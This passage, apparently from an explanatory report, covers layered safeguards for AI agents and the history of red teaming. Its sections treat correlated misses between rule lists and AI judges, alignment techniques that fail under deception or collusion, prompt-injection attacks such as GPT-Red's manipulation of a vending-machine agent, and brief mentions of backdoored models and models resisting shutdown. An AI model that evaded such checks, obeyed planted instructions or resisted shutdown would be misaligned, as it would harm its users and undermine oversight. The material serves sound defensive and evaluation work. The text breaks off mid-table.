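The first term is the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

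Suppose that half the inputs are easy, with a q of 2 per cent, and half are hard, with a q of 18 per cent. Each version fails on 10 per cent of inputs overall, so the product rule predicts that two versions will both fail on 1 per cent. The actual rate is half of 0.02² plus half of 0.18², or 1.64 per cent. Ten versions all fail together on about one in 56 million inputs, roughly 180 times as often as the product rule predicts.

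Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986 and found that it did not hold. Three years later, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions that teams build by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If the inputs that are easy for one method in the example above are hard for the other, both versions fail on only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 per cent, of inputs, which is fewer than if they failed independently. A company that adds a second AI model to check an agent is in roughly the position of Eckhardt and Lee's teams, while one that adds a different kind of check may get the benefit that Littlewood and Miller described.

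### A test on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether the checks that approve or block an agent's actions fail together. In one common arrangement, a list of rules first looks for dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action, such as a command that deletes a database, and then one or more AI judges read the action and give a verdict. Yang used 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts, 560 of which should be blocked, and compared the verdicts of 174 rules and four AI judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models). Every check judged every action, so Yang could count the dangerous actions that two checks both missed.

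| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, predicted | Both miss, observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.1 |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.3 |

The last column uses a measure that Yang defines as follows:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

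Dividing the log of a pair's joint miss rate by the log of the geometric mean of its two miss rates gives the number of independent layers, each missing dangerous actions at that mean rate, that would let through as many as the pair does. For the rule list and the judge, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. Dividing ln 0.0125 by ln 0.119 gives −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers. For the two judges, ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

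Claude Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Claude Haiku, the second judge, missed 29 of those, or about half, although it missed only a tenth of dangerous actions overall. The rule list missed only 7 of the 59. Some of the overlap between the judges comes from hard cases, as Eckhardt and Lee would have expected, but Yang could not settle how much. Estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent of the excess overlap, depending on the method.

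Using a judge from another company helped little. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, was given two of the three sets of actions, and each pairing with one of the other four judges counted as between 1.26 and 1.43 layers. This weakens the case for Satya Nadella's advice to have a second model check an agent's high-impact decisions. A second judge is still better than none, since Haiku caught 30 of the actions that Opus missed.

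The results also depend on whether a judge's request for human review counts as a catch. The table counts it as one, which is reasonable if a person then reads the action carefully. GPT-5.5 asked for review of 47 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if those count as caught and 9.8 per cent if they do not, and the second figure may be more accurate when approvers are tired. With requests for review counted as misses, the rule list plus one judge was still worth 1.9 to 2.1 layers, and any two of the four main judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4.

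A check's accuracy was a poor guide to how many dangerous actions it caught that other checks had missed. On the stricter count, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions, yet caught two or three of the actions each panel had missed. The main rule list caught between 17 and 28 of each panel's misses, while a fourth judge caught between none and 13.

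### What the test leaves open

The study has only one main rule list, which comes from Yang's own project, and most of the test actions favoured it because the project had used one set to tune the rules and had added rules when another set exposed gaps. The list missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in the third set, which covered cloud services and similar systems that the rules were not written for. Yang also tried 558 risky commands that another team had collected. Every check missed most of them, and the overlap between the rule list's failures and each judge's was only about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. In the main data, Yang detected no link between the rule list's failures and the judges', but seven joint misses is a small number, and Yang does not claim to have shown independence.

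A more serious limit is that nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, and can add text meant to mislead the judge. Yang cites an earlier study that tested seven defences built around one model against an attacker who adapted. It found correlated failures in all fifteen pairs it could measure.

Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If 1.25 per cent of dangerous actions get through, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who makes the agent attempt 100 different ones has about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The military idea is useful here, because a barrier does more good when somebody acts on the warning it gives. If the first blocked action suspends the agent and alerts a person, the attacker has to succeed at the first attempt, and the chance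 stays at 1.25 per cent.

### Seven alignment techniques

AI developers also rely on layers when they try to make models share their aims, which is known as alignment. Dung and Mai note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to defence in depth in describing their approach to safety. No single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so developers hope that several together will be. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

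- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers do without it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes far more capable than people, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in its development, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
- **Spread:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
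- **Judging:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalising:** a model that behaves well in training behaves badly in unfamiliar situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | capability, deception, spread, judging, generalising |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | the same five, and collusion |
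| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | the same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | capability, collusion, spread, judging, generalising; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | deception, generalising |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | cost; capability and collusion unclear |
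| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results | cost, generalising |

These entries follow the paper's summary table. The authors are more pessimistic in the text, where they count capability against Scientist AI, and deception and collusion against iterated amplification.

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already build models, but they share five of the seven conditions. A developer who uses all three may therefore get less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, which is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. That research may not succeed, because it is still uncertain whether debate works in practice.

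The comparison, which its authors call exploratory, is a set of reasoned judgements. It can show that techniques which look like separate layers share a weakness, but not how often they would fail together. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception and still fail with different models. Yang could count joint misses among 560 dangerous actions, but nobody can run hundreds of AI catastrophes to see which techniques would have prevented them. Until someone finds a substitute for that experiment, a developer has no grounds for multiplying the techniques' failure rates and quoting the result as a safety level.

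Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If models trained with current methods began to resist shutdown, for example, developers would want another training method ready. Computing had mostly dropped reserves from defence in depth, and this risk seems a good reason to bring them back.

### Choosing layers and testing them together

The habit worth keeping is to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons, and then to measure what gets past all of them. The agent that enters a paper supplier's invoices in the ledger might have an access token that covers only 12 emails, label checks on where it may send data, a rule list and an AI judge. An instruction planted in an email may mislead both the agent and the judge, but it cannot extend the token to a thirteenth email. An administrator who controls the token, the labels and the rules could disable all three with one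 mistake, so different people should control them. Having the safeguards act at different stages of an attack also helps, because a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

To test the safeguards together, the company can run each of a few hundred known dangerous actions through every safeguard, even after one has blocked it, and count the actions that all of them miss. Some of the actions should come from areas that nobody considered when writing the rules. The test should also include harmless actions, because people will soon switch off safeguards that block half the agent's proper work.

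The company has to repeat the test whenever a safeguard changes, and it may not know when that happens. In Yang's study, an older version of Claude Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for a newer one, mostly without notice. Two versions of Claude Sonnet missed 95 and 21 of the same 560 dangerous actions. A fixed set of actions covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so the company also needs people to look for others by trying to break in.

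## Red teams and blue teams, from break-in tests to AI models

Armed forces have long had some of their own officers play the enemy. In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted a war game in which two sides moved red and blue blocks across a map while an umpire decided the outcome of each clash. Armies and fleets later did the same with real troops and ships. In February 1932 the American admiral Harry Yarnell, commanding the attackers in an exercise off Hawaii, sent carrier aircraft on a mock raid against Pearl Harbor early on a Sunday morning and surprised the defenders. The base was still vulnerable to such a raid in December 1941, when Japanese carriers attacked it in much the same way.

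During the Cold War, American planners usually used red for the Soviet side and blue for their own, and computer security adopted both names. A red team is useful because people who plan a defence tend to expect the attack they planned for, while a colleague whose job is to win will look for a different one. A military exercise also has defenders who learn from it, an umpire both sides accept and a commander who can order changes, but computer security copied the attackers first and was slow to add the other roles.

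### The tiger teams always got in

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, US agencies and their contractors asked small groups of specialists, called tiger teams, to break into shared computers. In the published record, the teams always succeeded. *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 article by Karger and Schell that reprints their 1974 Air Force report, mentions repeated break-ins on Honeywell's and IBM's main operating systems. Karger and Schell complain that the systems' managers seldom let anyone publish the details, which kept other designers from learning from them but did not stop skilled attackers. Weissman's chapter in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) quotes a 1976 study of an IBM system in which testers found more than 20 weaknesses in under ten hours of work, and then about one more per tester per hour.

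In the early 1980s a secretive agency gave a team a week to read a dummy file on a computer that the agency considered well protected. Within an hour the team had found flaws and planted code to bypass the access controls. The code was misplaced by a few bytes, which made the team's terminal print endlessly. While the agency's observer watched, the team used a second terminal to correct the running operating system, which it had no permission to modify. The agency stopped the test at once. Weissman uses the story to argue that hunting for a particular file wastes a tester's time, because the flaws matter more than whatever they expose.

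Red teams were still winning two decades later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses* (2000) reports that in two years its team beat all 35 systems it targeted, either by breaking in or by devising a mock attack that worked. The team used only publicly known methods, and sometimes told the customer exactly how and when it would attack. Well-fortified systems lasted some minutes longer. The report is the laboratory's publicity for its own team, but the perfect score is plausible given the earlier record. Such a score doesn't help a customer tell a good system from a bad one, so the team also recorded where and when it had attacked and how long each defence had lasted.

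### The Multics evaluation

The best-documented tiger team attacked Multics, Honeywell's time-sharing system. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted one machine to serve everyone from uncleared users to those cleared for Top Secret. The Air Force offered Honeywell a project to make Multics safe enough for this, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force then ordered the tiger team's evaluation to prove Honeywell wrong.

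Schell and Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, led the attack, with help from MITRE. Both had worked on Multics as students, but they had left the project months before anyone proposed the evaluation. At MIT they used ordinary accounts, on computer time the Air Force had bought, and read source code open to every user. They worked out their attacks on another Multics machine, at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, so that crashes would not alert anyone at MIT. This mostly worked, though they crashed the MIT machine twice through typing mistakes.

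Karger and Schell exploited several flaws, including one in how the protected core of the system checked requests. When an ordinary program asked the core to write a result at some address, the core checked that the program was allowed to write there, then looked up the address again to do the writing. Karger and Schell supplied an address that changed with each lookup, so that it led to a permitted place during the check and into the core's own memory during the write. AI agents can have the same flaw. If a manager approves a payment from an invoice file, and the agent reads the file again before paying, somebody may have changed the account number in between.

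Once inside, the testers could change the identity that the system had stored for them and open any file as its owner, while the public list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They could also reset the dates recording when someone last changed a file. Van Vleck had written the code that was supposed to protect the passwords, and recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the testers handed over a slip of paper with Van Vleck's own password on it at a meeting at Honeywell.

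The attacks in the report took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Karger and Schell judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming could have done the same.

They also wanted to know whether a spy could plant a trap door, a hidden way in, and have the manufacturer deliver it. At MIT, they first put one in a routine that the maintainers were about to rewrite, so they moved it to another routine. The trap door opened only for a program that supplied a secret 72-bit key, so finding it by accident was practically impossible. They told Honeywell in the spring of 1973, and the company removed it before it reached other customers.

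They then planted a trap door in the software for Honeywell's new machine, the 6180, by altering a routine on the development system at MIT. The trap door was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it work. Honeywell shipped it to customers, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had arrived at the Pentagon. Their June 1974 report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when the altered routine returned an odd error during General Motors' intensive security audit of its own Multics machine.

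Honeywell and its partners fixed many of the flaws in Multics. Because of the flaw in address checking, two MIT researchers proposed that the hardware do the check, and Honeywell built this into its new machine, the 6180. Stronger scrambling replaced the old password protection. Honeywell also added secrecy labels to the standard product, which later helped Multics earn its B2 grade under the Orange Book. But the 6180 had flaws of its own. Karger and Schell went from suspecting one of them to having a working attack in under five hours, and in September 1973 they used it to print an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. The message quoted a Honeywell press release that had wrongly said the Air Force now certified Multics as secure. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974.

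The main recommendation was to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. The tiger team had convinced people that Multics was insecure, and Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began the rebuilding. The Air Force stopped paying for it in August 1976, and it was not finished.

Karger and Schell acknowledged that a team trying to break into a system can show that flaws exist but never that none remain, and that it has almost no chance of finding malicious code that waits for a secret key. The second limit also applies to AI models. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the input, and a red team that does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it.

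### The flaw hypothesis method

A team that simply pokes at a system finds whatever its members happen to think of. In the early 1970s Clark Weissman, who had designed the controls of ADEPT-50, turned the work into a procedure called the flaw hypothesis method. Universities still teach it. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) sets it out in five steps:

1. **Gather information** until the team understands how the system works.
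2. **Suggest flaws** that the system might have, drawing on experience with similar systems.
3. **Test** the suggestions.
4. **Generalise** from each confirmed flaw to find others like it.
5. **Remove** the flaws. The course marks this step "maybe", because testers usually leave it out.

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes a one-semester project in which twelve students at the University of Michigan attacked the university's own time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 accounts. The computing centre had invited them, and its staff spent the first weeks explaining the system. The students suspected that some system routines checked the addresses a user supplied but did not protect the list of addresses from later changes. A small test program confirmed that a user could make such a routine overwrite an entry in the list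 after the check, and so write into a protected area. The students then found the same mistake in several other routines.

They also worked out which protections depended on which others. Anyone who could alter that one protected area could switch off the rest, so the team stopped looking for things to do after a break-in and looked for other ways to reach that area. The file system withstood every direct attack, but an intruder could bypass it. By the time the paper appeared, the computing centre had removed all the known flaws. One of them had leaked during the project, and the students were more careful afterwards.

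Weissman gives typical figures for a weakly protected system. A team of four working for six months writes up about 1,000 possible flaws on standard sheets, estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The team examines the 400 or so that look most promising, mostly by reading code and documents instead of running tests, and confirms 50 to 100. After six months the testers are worn out and should move to other work.

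The plan also has to state when the test ends, because testers could keep searching for flaws indefinitely. The manufacturer must not change the system during the test, even to fix a flaw. Weissman wants the whole test repeated after any repair, since repairs can introduce new flaws. If the testers find a serious flaw after the customer has accepted the system, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer has to fix it and who pays. If they test before acceptance, the manufacturer cannot predict the cost of the repairs or the length of the delay. Weissman did not resolve this dispute, and AI developers and their customers now face a version of it.

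### Eligible Receiver 97

Tiger teams tested machines, but in 1997 the US armed forces used a red team to test the people who were supposed to defend them. According to Slate's *Inside the NSA’s Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), specialists had been detecting frequent break-ins on military networks, but few senior officers took any notice. Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, proposed a real attack during Eligible Receiver, an annual Joint Staff exercise. The attackers came from the defensive side of the NSA.

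The exercise ran from 9 to 13 June. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the first phase was a simulated attack on the power supply and emergency telephone lines of several American cities, based on weaknesses that officials had assessed beforehand. In the second phase the red team actually broke into military computers, where it changed and removed data and interrupted email, using only commonly available hacking tools. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs a third phase from newly declassified documents, involving a hijacked ship and hostages. The red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Its chief targeting officer later said that the blue team was on the run by the third day, and that the attackers had used only about 30 per cent of what they had.

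The most useful findings were about the defenders and would not have appeared in a list of software flaws. The defenders had little ability to detect an attack or tell who was behind it, and nobody was in charge of coordinating the defence of the department's networks. Decisions were too slow to keep up with the attacks.

The organisers briefed senior leaders quickly, but repairs took longer. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* lists briefings for senior commanders on 25 June, the armed services on 2 July and the Secretary of Defense on 3 July. In February 1998 intruders broke into military computers through a well-known flaw, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. Officials worried about a link to the planned operations in the Gulf, but the culprits turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, possibly with help from abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that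 the incident had confirmed the exercise's findings, which means the problems were still there eight months later.

In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which after several reorganisations became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to this. The two teenagers' intrusions probably contributed too. Even so, Eligible Receiver, unlike the Multics evaluation, had an audience with the authority to reorganise the defence.

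### How a modern exercise works

A company running a smaller exercise like Eligible Receiver first agrees on rules. Suppose the wholesaler whose agent enters suppliers' invoices in the ledger wants to test the agent for a week. The red team may send emails from outside and control one fake supplier. It may not make real payments or touch customers' records, and it must stop if the ledger fails. The blue team is the staff who normally watch the alerts. A referee, often called the white team, knows the whole plan, can halt the exercise, and can tell the blue team whether an alarming email is part of the exercise or a real attack.

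Afterwards the two teams compare notes. They might find that the red team's planted instruction reached the agent at 10:02, and that at 10:03 the mail server refused the agent's request for a thirteenth email and sent an alert to a shared inbox, where an analyst opened it at 14:40. The access control worked, but the company took four and a half hours to learn of the attack. The red team's report alone would probably have recorded only that the attack failed.

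The review should produce a repair, a named person responsible for it and a date. In this case, somebody has to send such alerts to whoever is on duty. The red team then repeats the attack and then tries a variation, because a hasty repair may stop only the version the testers used.

In a "purple" exercise, the red and blue teams sit together. The attackers try one technique, the defenders check whether they can see it, and they adjust their alarms before the next attempt. This is the quickest way to improve detection. But because the defenders know what is coming, the exercise doesn't show whether they would have noticed a real attack.

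Financial regulators combine the two. The Bank of England began a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study which groups would plausibly attack the bank and how those groups work. A red team then imitates them against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, and only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. At the end, the attackers and defenders review the attack together in a purple session, and the bank has to give its supervisor a plan for fixing the weaknesses found.

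Weissman would have preferred to test a separate copy of the system, since a test can damage a live one. The regulators accept that risk because a copy doesn't include the people who defend the real system, such as the night shift and overworked analysts. Their scheme is the closest civilian equivalent to a military exercise. It has an enemy modelled on real ones, defenders who aren't warned, a referee, and an authority that expects changes.

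### What AI red teams test

In AI the term "red teaming" covers very different kinds of work, depending on what the testers attack.

| Target | What the testers do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Type requests meant to make it break its rules | Damage that becomes possible once it has tools |
| An agent | Plant instructions in emails, web pages or files that it reads | Weak passwords, missing logs, slow staff |
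| The whole product | Attack the agent, its accounts and the people around it | Rare failures of the model, because each test is slow |

For the wholesaler, a test of the model would show whether it obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, and a test of the agent would show whether it then sends the salary file. Only a test of the whole product would have found the alert in the shared inbox.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. OpenAI has brought in outsiders since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes three decisions that shape such a test: whom to invite, how much access to give them and what instructions they get. A tester with only a customer's access is in the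 position of an ordinary attacker. A tester who can use an early version without its filters will find more of the model's own weaknesses per hour, just as Karger and Schell found more by reading the source code, but some of them may be out of reach in the finished product.

In the spring of 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings, trying, for example, to make them leak data or break a company's policy. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000, or about 3 per cent, worked. Even at that rate, nearly all the agents took most of the forbidden actions within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

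### Automated attackers

People are slow at this work, so developers have tried to automate it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that early automated attackers tended either to repeat known tricks or to produce new attacks that did not work.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger attacker, a model trained against a group of other models in simulated tasks. Each task's rules specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a real failure, and the defending models earned one for resisting and still finishing their work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of the largest runs OpenAI does after a model's initial training.

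OpenAI then compared how often GPT-Red and human attackers succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. The comparison does not adjust for effort, and a machine can try more attacks than a person. But real attackers can also use machines, so the 84 per cent figure is the better guide to the danger.

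GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent from the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

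The main purpose of GPT-Red was to produce attacks for training the next model, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ability on ordinary work. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

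This is a large improvement, and it came from a full cycle of attack, repair and retest. However, the figure of 0.05 per cent may not hold against a different attacker, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker that tested it. A different attacker may use methods that were absent from both the training and the test.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team attacks an agent 300 times and fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to get a limit with 95 per cent confidence is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

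(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is just under 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent that receives 1,000 hostile emails a year will obey about ten of them. To support a limit of 0.05 per cent, a team would need about 6,000 attempts without a success.

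The attempts also have to be independent, and they often are not. If the 300 consist of 10 ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the team has really made 10 attempts, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, shows the effect in a test that did find failures. Attackers succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with one attempt, 34 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 40 and over 99 per cent. Some goals were evidently much harder to achieve than others, so the average rate is a poor guide to the easiest goal, which a real attacker will choose.

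Most importantly, the limit holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. In late 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those earlier results may have been accurate for the older attacks.

Geer and Harthorne argue in *Penetration Testing* that such tests can at most prove a system insecure, since proving it secure would require a complete list of possible weaknesses. The objection also applies to the 3/n rule, which gives a number only for a known collection of attacks. That number is useful for comparing this month's agent with last month's, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

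### Standards, law and the charge of theatre

In 2024 Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". They found that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, their setting and what happened to the results, so a company could announce that it had red-teamed a model without anyone knowing what that meant. Ahmad and colleagues count greater public trust among the benefits of red teaming. The criticism applies most strongly to this benefit, because a test can raise trust without making anything safer.

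Developers reasonably reply that looking for unknown dangers is exploratory work, and that a fixed list of attacks would soon go stale, or developers would train their models to pass it. The flaw hypothesis method never had a standard list either, but its testers kept written records of every suspected flaw, confirmed or not. AI red teams could adopt that standard without limiting what they try. UC Davis teaches that the value of a penetration study lies more in its documentation and conclusions than in whether the testers got in. By that measure, a press release that mentions "extensive red teaming" is close to worthless, while a report that gives the targets, the testers' access, the number of attempts and the failures is useful even if it is embarrassing.

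The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But the Act sets no minimum number of attack attempts and no pass mark. Its testing duty also applies to the model, whereas the rule for banks covers the whole organisation, including the people on duty.

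### Who notices, who repairs and who tests again

Most AI red teaming still resembles the tiger teams more than Eligible Receiver. The models that GPT-Red trained against are called defenders, but they only resist attacks. A blue team would be the people who notice that an agent has gone wrong and repair the damage. For the vending machine, useful measures would be how long the operator took to notice an expensive item on sale for 50 cents and whether anyone restored the other customer's cancelled order.

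It is often unclear who should fix a flaw, because one company makes the model and another builds the product. OpenAI can train a model to resist manipulation better, but it cannot set another company's prices. The vending machine's system allowed any item to be priced as low as 50 cents. If Andon Labs set a separate minimum for each item, in ordinary software that the agent could not change, that attack would fail even if it fooled the model. Retraining the model would take OpenAI months and would only make the attack less likely to succeed. A company that buys an agent should therefore specify in the contract who fixes which kind of flaw and how quickly, a question Weissman could not answer for the Navy.

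AI differs most from Multics in retesting. Honeywell's customers knew when a new version arrived because somebody had to install it. An AI model can change without notice, and the results of the 300 clean attempts then no longer apply. An automated attacker can repeat those attempts in an afternoon, so the company can make the retest a condition of every change and save its human testers for attacks not yet on the list.

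## The kill chain, from military targeting to network intrusions and AI agents

A red team's report usually describes an attack in order, from the first email to the stolen file. Many security teams plan their defences around that sequence, which they call a kill chain. They took the term from the US Air Force, which used it for its own attacks.

### Six steps to a target

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how the remark became an unofficial slogan, to which the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess". The full sequence has six steps:

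1. **Find:** sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. **Fix:** analysts work out exactly where it is.
3. **Track:** sensors follow it as it moves.
4. **Target:** commanders decide whether to attack it, and with what.
5. **Engage:** a crew carries out the attack.
6. **Assess:** analysts check the result and advise whether to strike again.

A failure at any step stops the attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American aircraft could find them. The crews broke the chain by moving, even though the aircraft and their bombs worked.

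The Air Force responded by trying to speed up its chain. Over Kosovo in 1999, it could photograph a possible target, analyse the picture and pass the details to a waiting aircraft in as little as 12 minutes, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine article of 2000. The magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reports that by 2003 the Air Force wanted to strike mobile targets in under ten minutes. On one training flight, British pilots following spoken directions took about ten minutes to spot a target, while American pilots who received its position over a data link took less than one. But people could still be the slowest part of the chain. In the Kosovo campaign, more than a dozen countries voted on possible targets, and each took an average of 14 days to approve.

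### The defender breaks the enemy's chain

For years, spies had been sending malicious emails to staff at Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft and missiles. In 2011, three of the company's analysts, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, reversed the military idea in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. In their version, the intruder carries out the chain and the defender tries to break it. They argued against the usual practice of responding only after a break-in and then looking for a flaw to fix, which does little against an intruder who keeps coming back and exploiting flaws nobody has seen before.

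They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the intruder chooses targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference programmes.
2. **Weaponisation:** the intruder hides a remote-control program in a file, often a PDF or an Office document, with code that exploits a software flaw.
3. **Delivery:** the intruder gets the file to the victim. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
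4. **Exploitation:** the code runs, through a flaw in the software or because the user falls for a trick.
5. **Installation:** the code installs a backdoor, so that the intruder can stay.
6. **Command and control:** the backdoor contacts a server on the internet, through which the intruder gives it orders.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the intruder copies files, damages data or moves on to another machine.

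For each phase, the defender asks which safeguards could counter it. Hutchins and colleagues took six kinds of action from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The table below paraphrases their examples in plainer words.

| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Website statistics | Firewall rules | | | |
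| Weaponisation | Network alarm | Network blocking | | | |
| Delivery | Alert employee | Web filter | Virus scan on arrival | Queue for incoming mail | |
| Exploitation | Alarm on the computer | Software update | Block on running data as code | | |
| Installation | Alarm on the computer | Program confined to one folder | Antivirus program | | |
| Command and control | Network alarm | Firewall rules | Network blocking | Deliberately slow connection | False server address |
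| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Limit on data speed | Decoy system |

The sixth column, "destroy", was empty in the original. A company that destroyed an intruder's server would probably break the law, so this part of the military doctrine did not carry over. The table is mainly useful for showing gaps. In this example, nothing denies an intruder the final step, even though the damage happens there.

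The weaponisation phase is hard to defend against because it happens on the intruder's own computer. The defender sees only the finished file and has to work out from it how the intruder made it.

### Three kinds of indicator

A defender needs indicators to recognise a returning intruder. These are pieces of information that objectively describe an intrusion, and Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An atomic indicator, such as an email address or a network address, can't be split further without losing its meaning. A computed indicator is calculated from data, such as a file's hash, a short code used to identify the file. A behavioural indicator combines other indicators to describe what the intruder does, such as getting in through one backdoor and then replacing it with another.

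Analysts load the indicators from one intrusion into their tools. When the tools find a match, the analysts investigate it and usually discover more indicators. A bad indicator can start the same cycle. For example, if somebody mistakenly adds the address of an ordinary mail service, the tools will flag harmless messages, and the analysts may extract more useless indicators from those.

### Three emails in March 2009

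Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the method with three emails that Lockheed Martin received in one month. The email of 3 March appeared to come from someone at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and went to five employees who had received similar messages before. Its PDF attachment exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. Anyone who opened the PDF would have seen a genuine form from the institute's website while the file installed a backdoor. The other two emails shared some, but not all, of these details.

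| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
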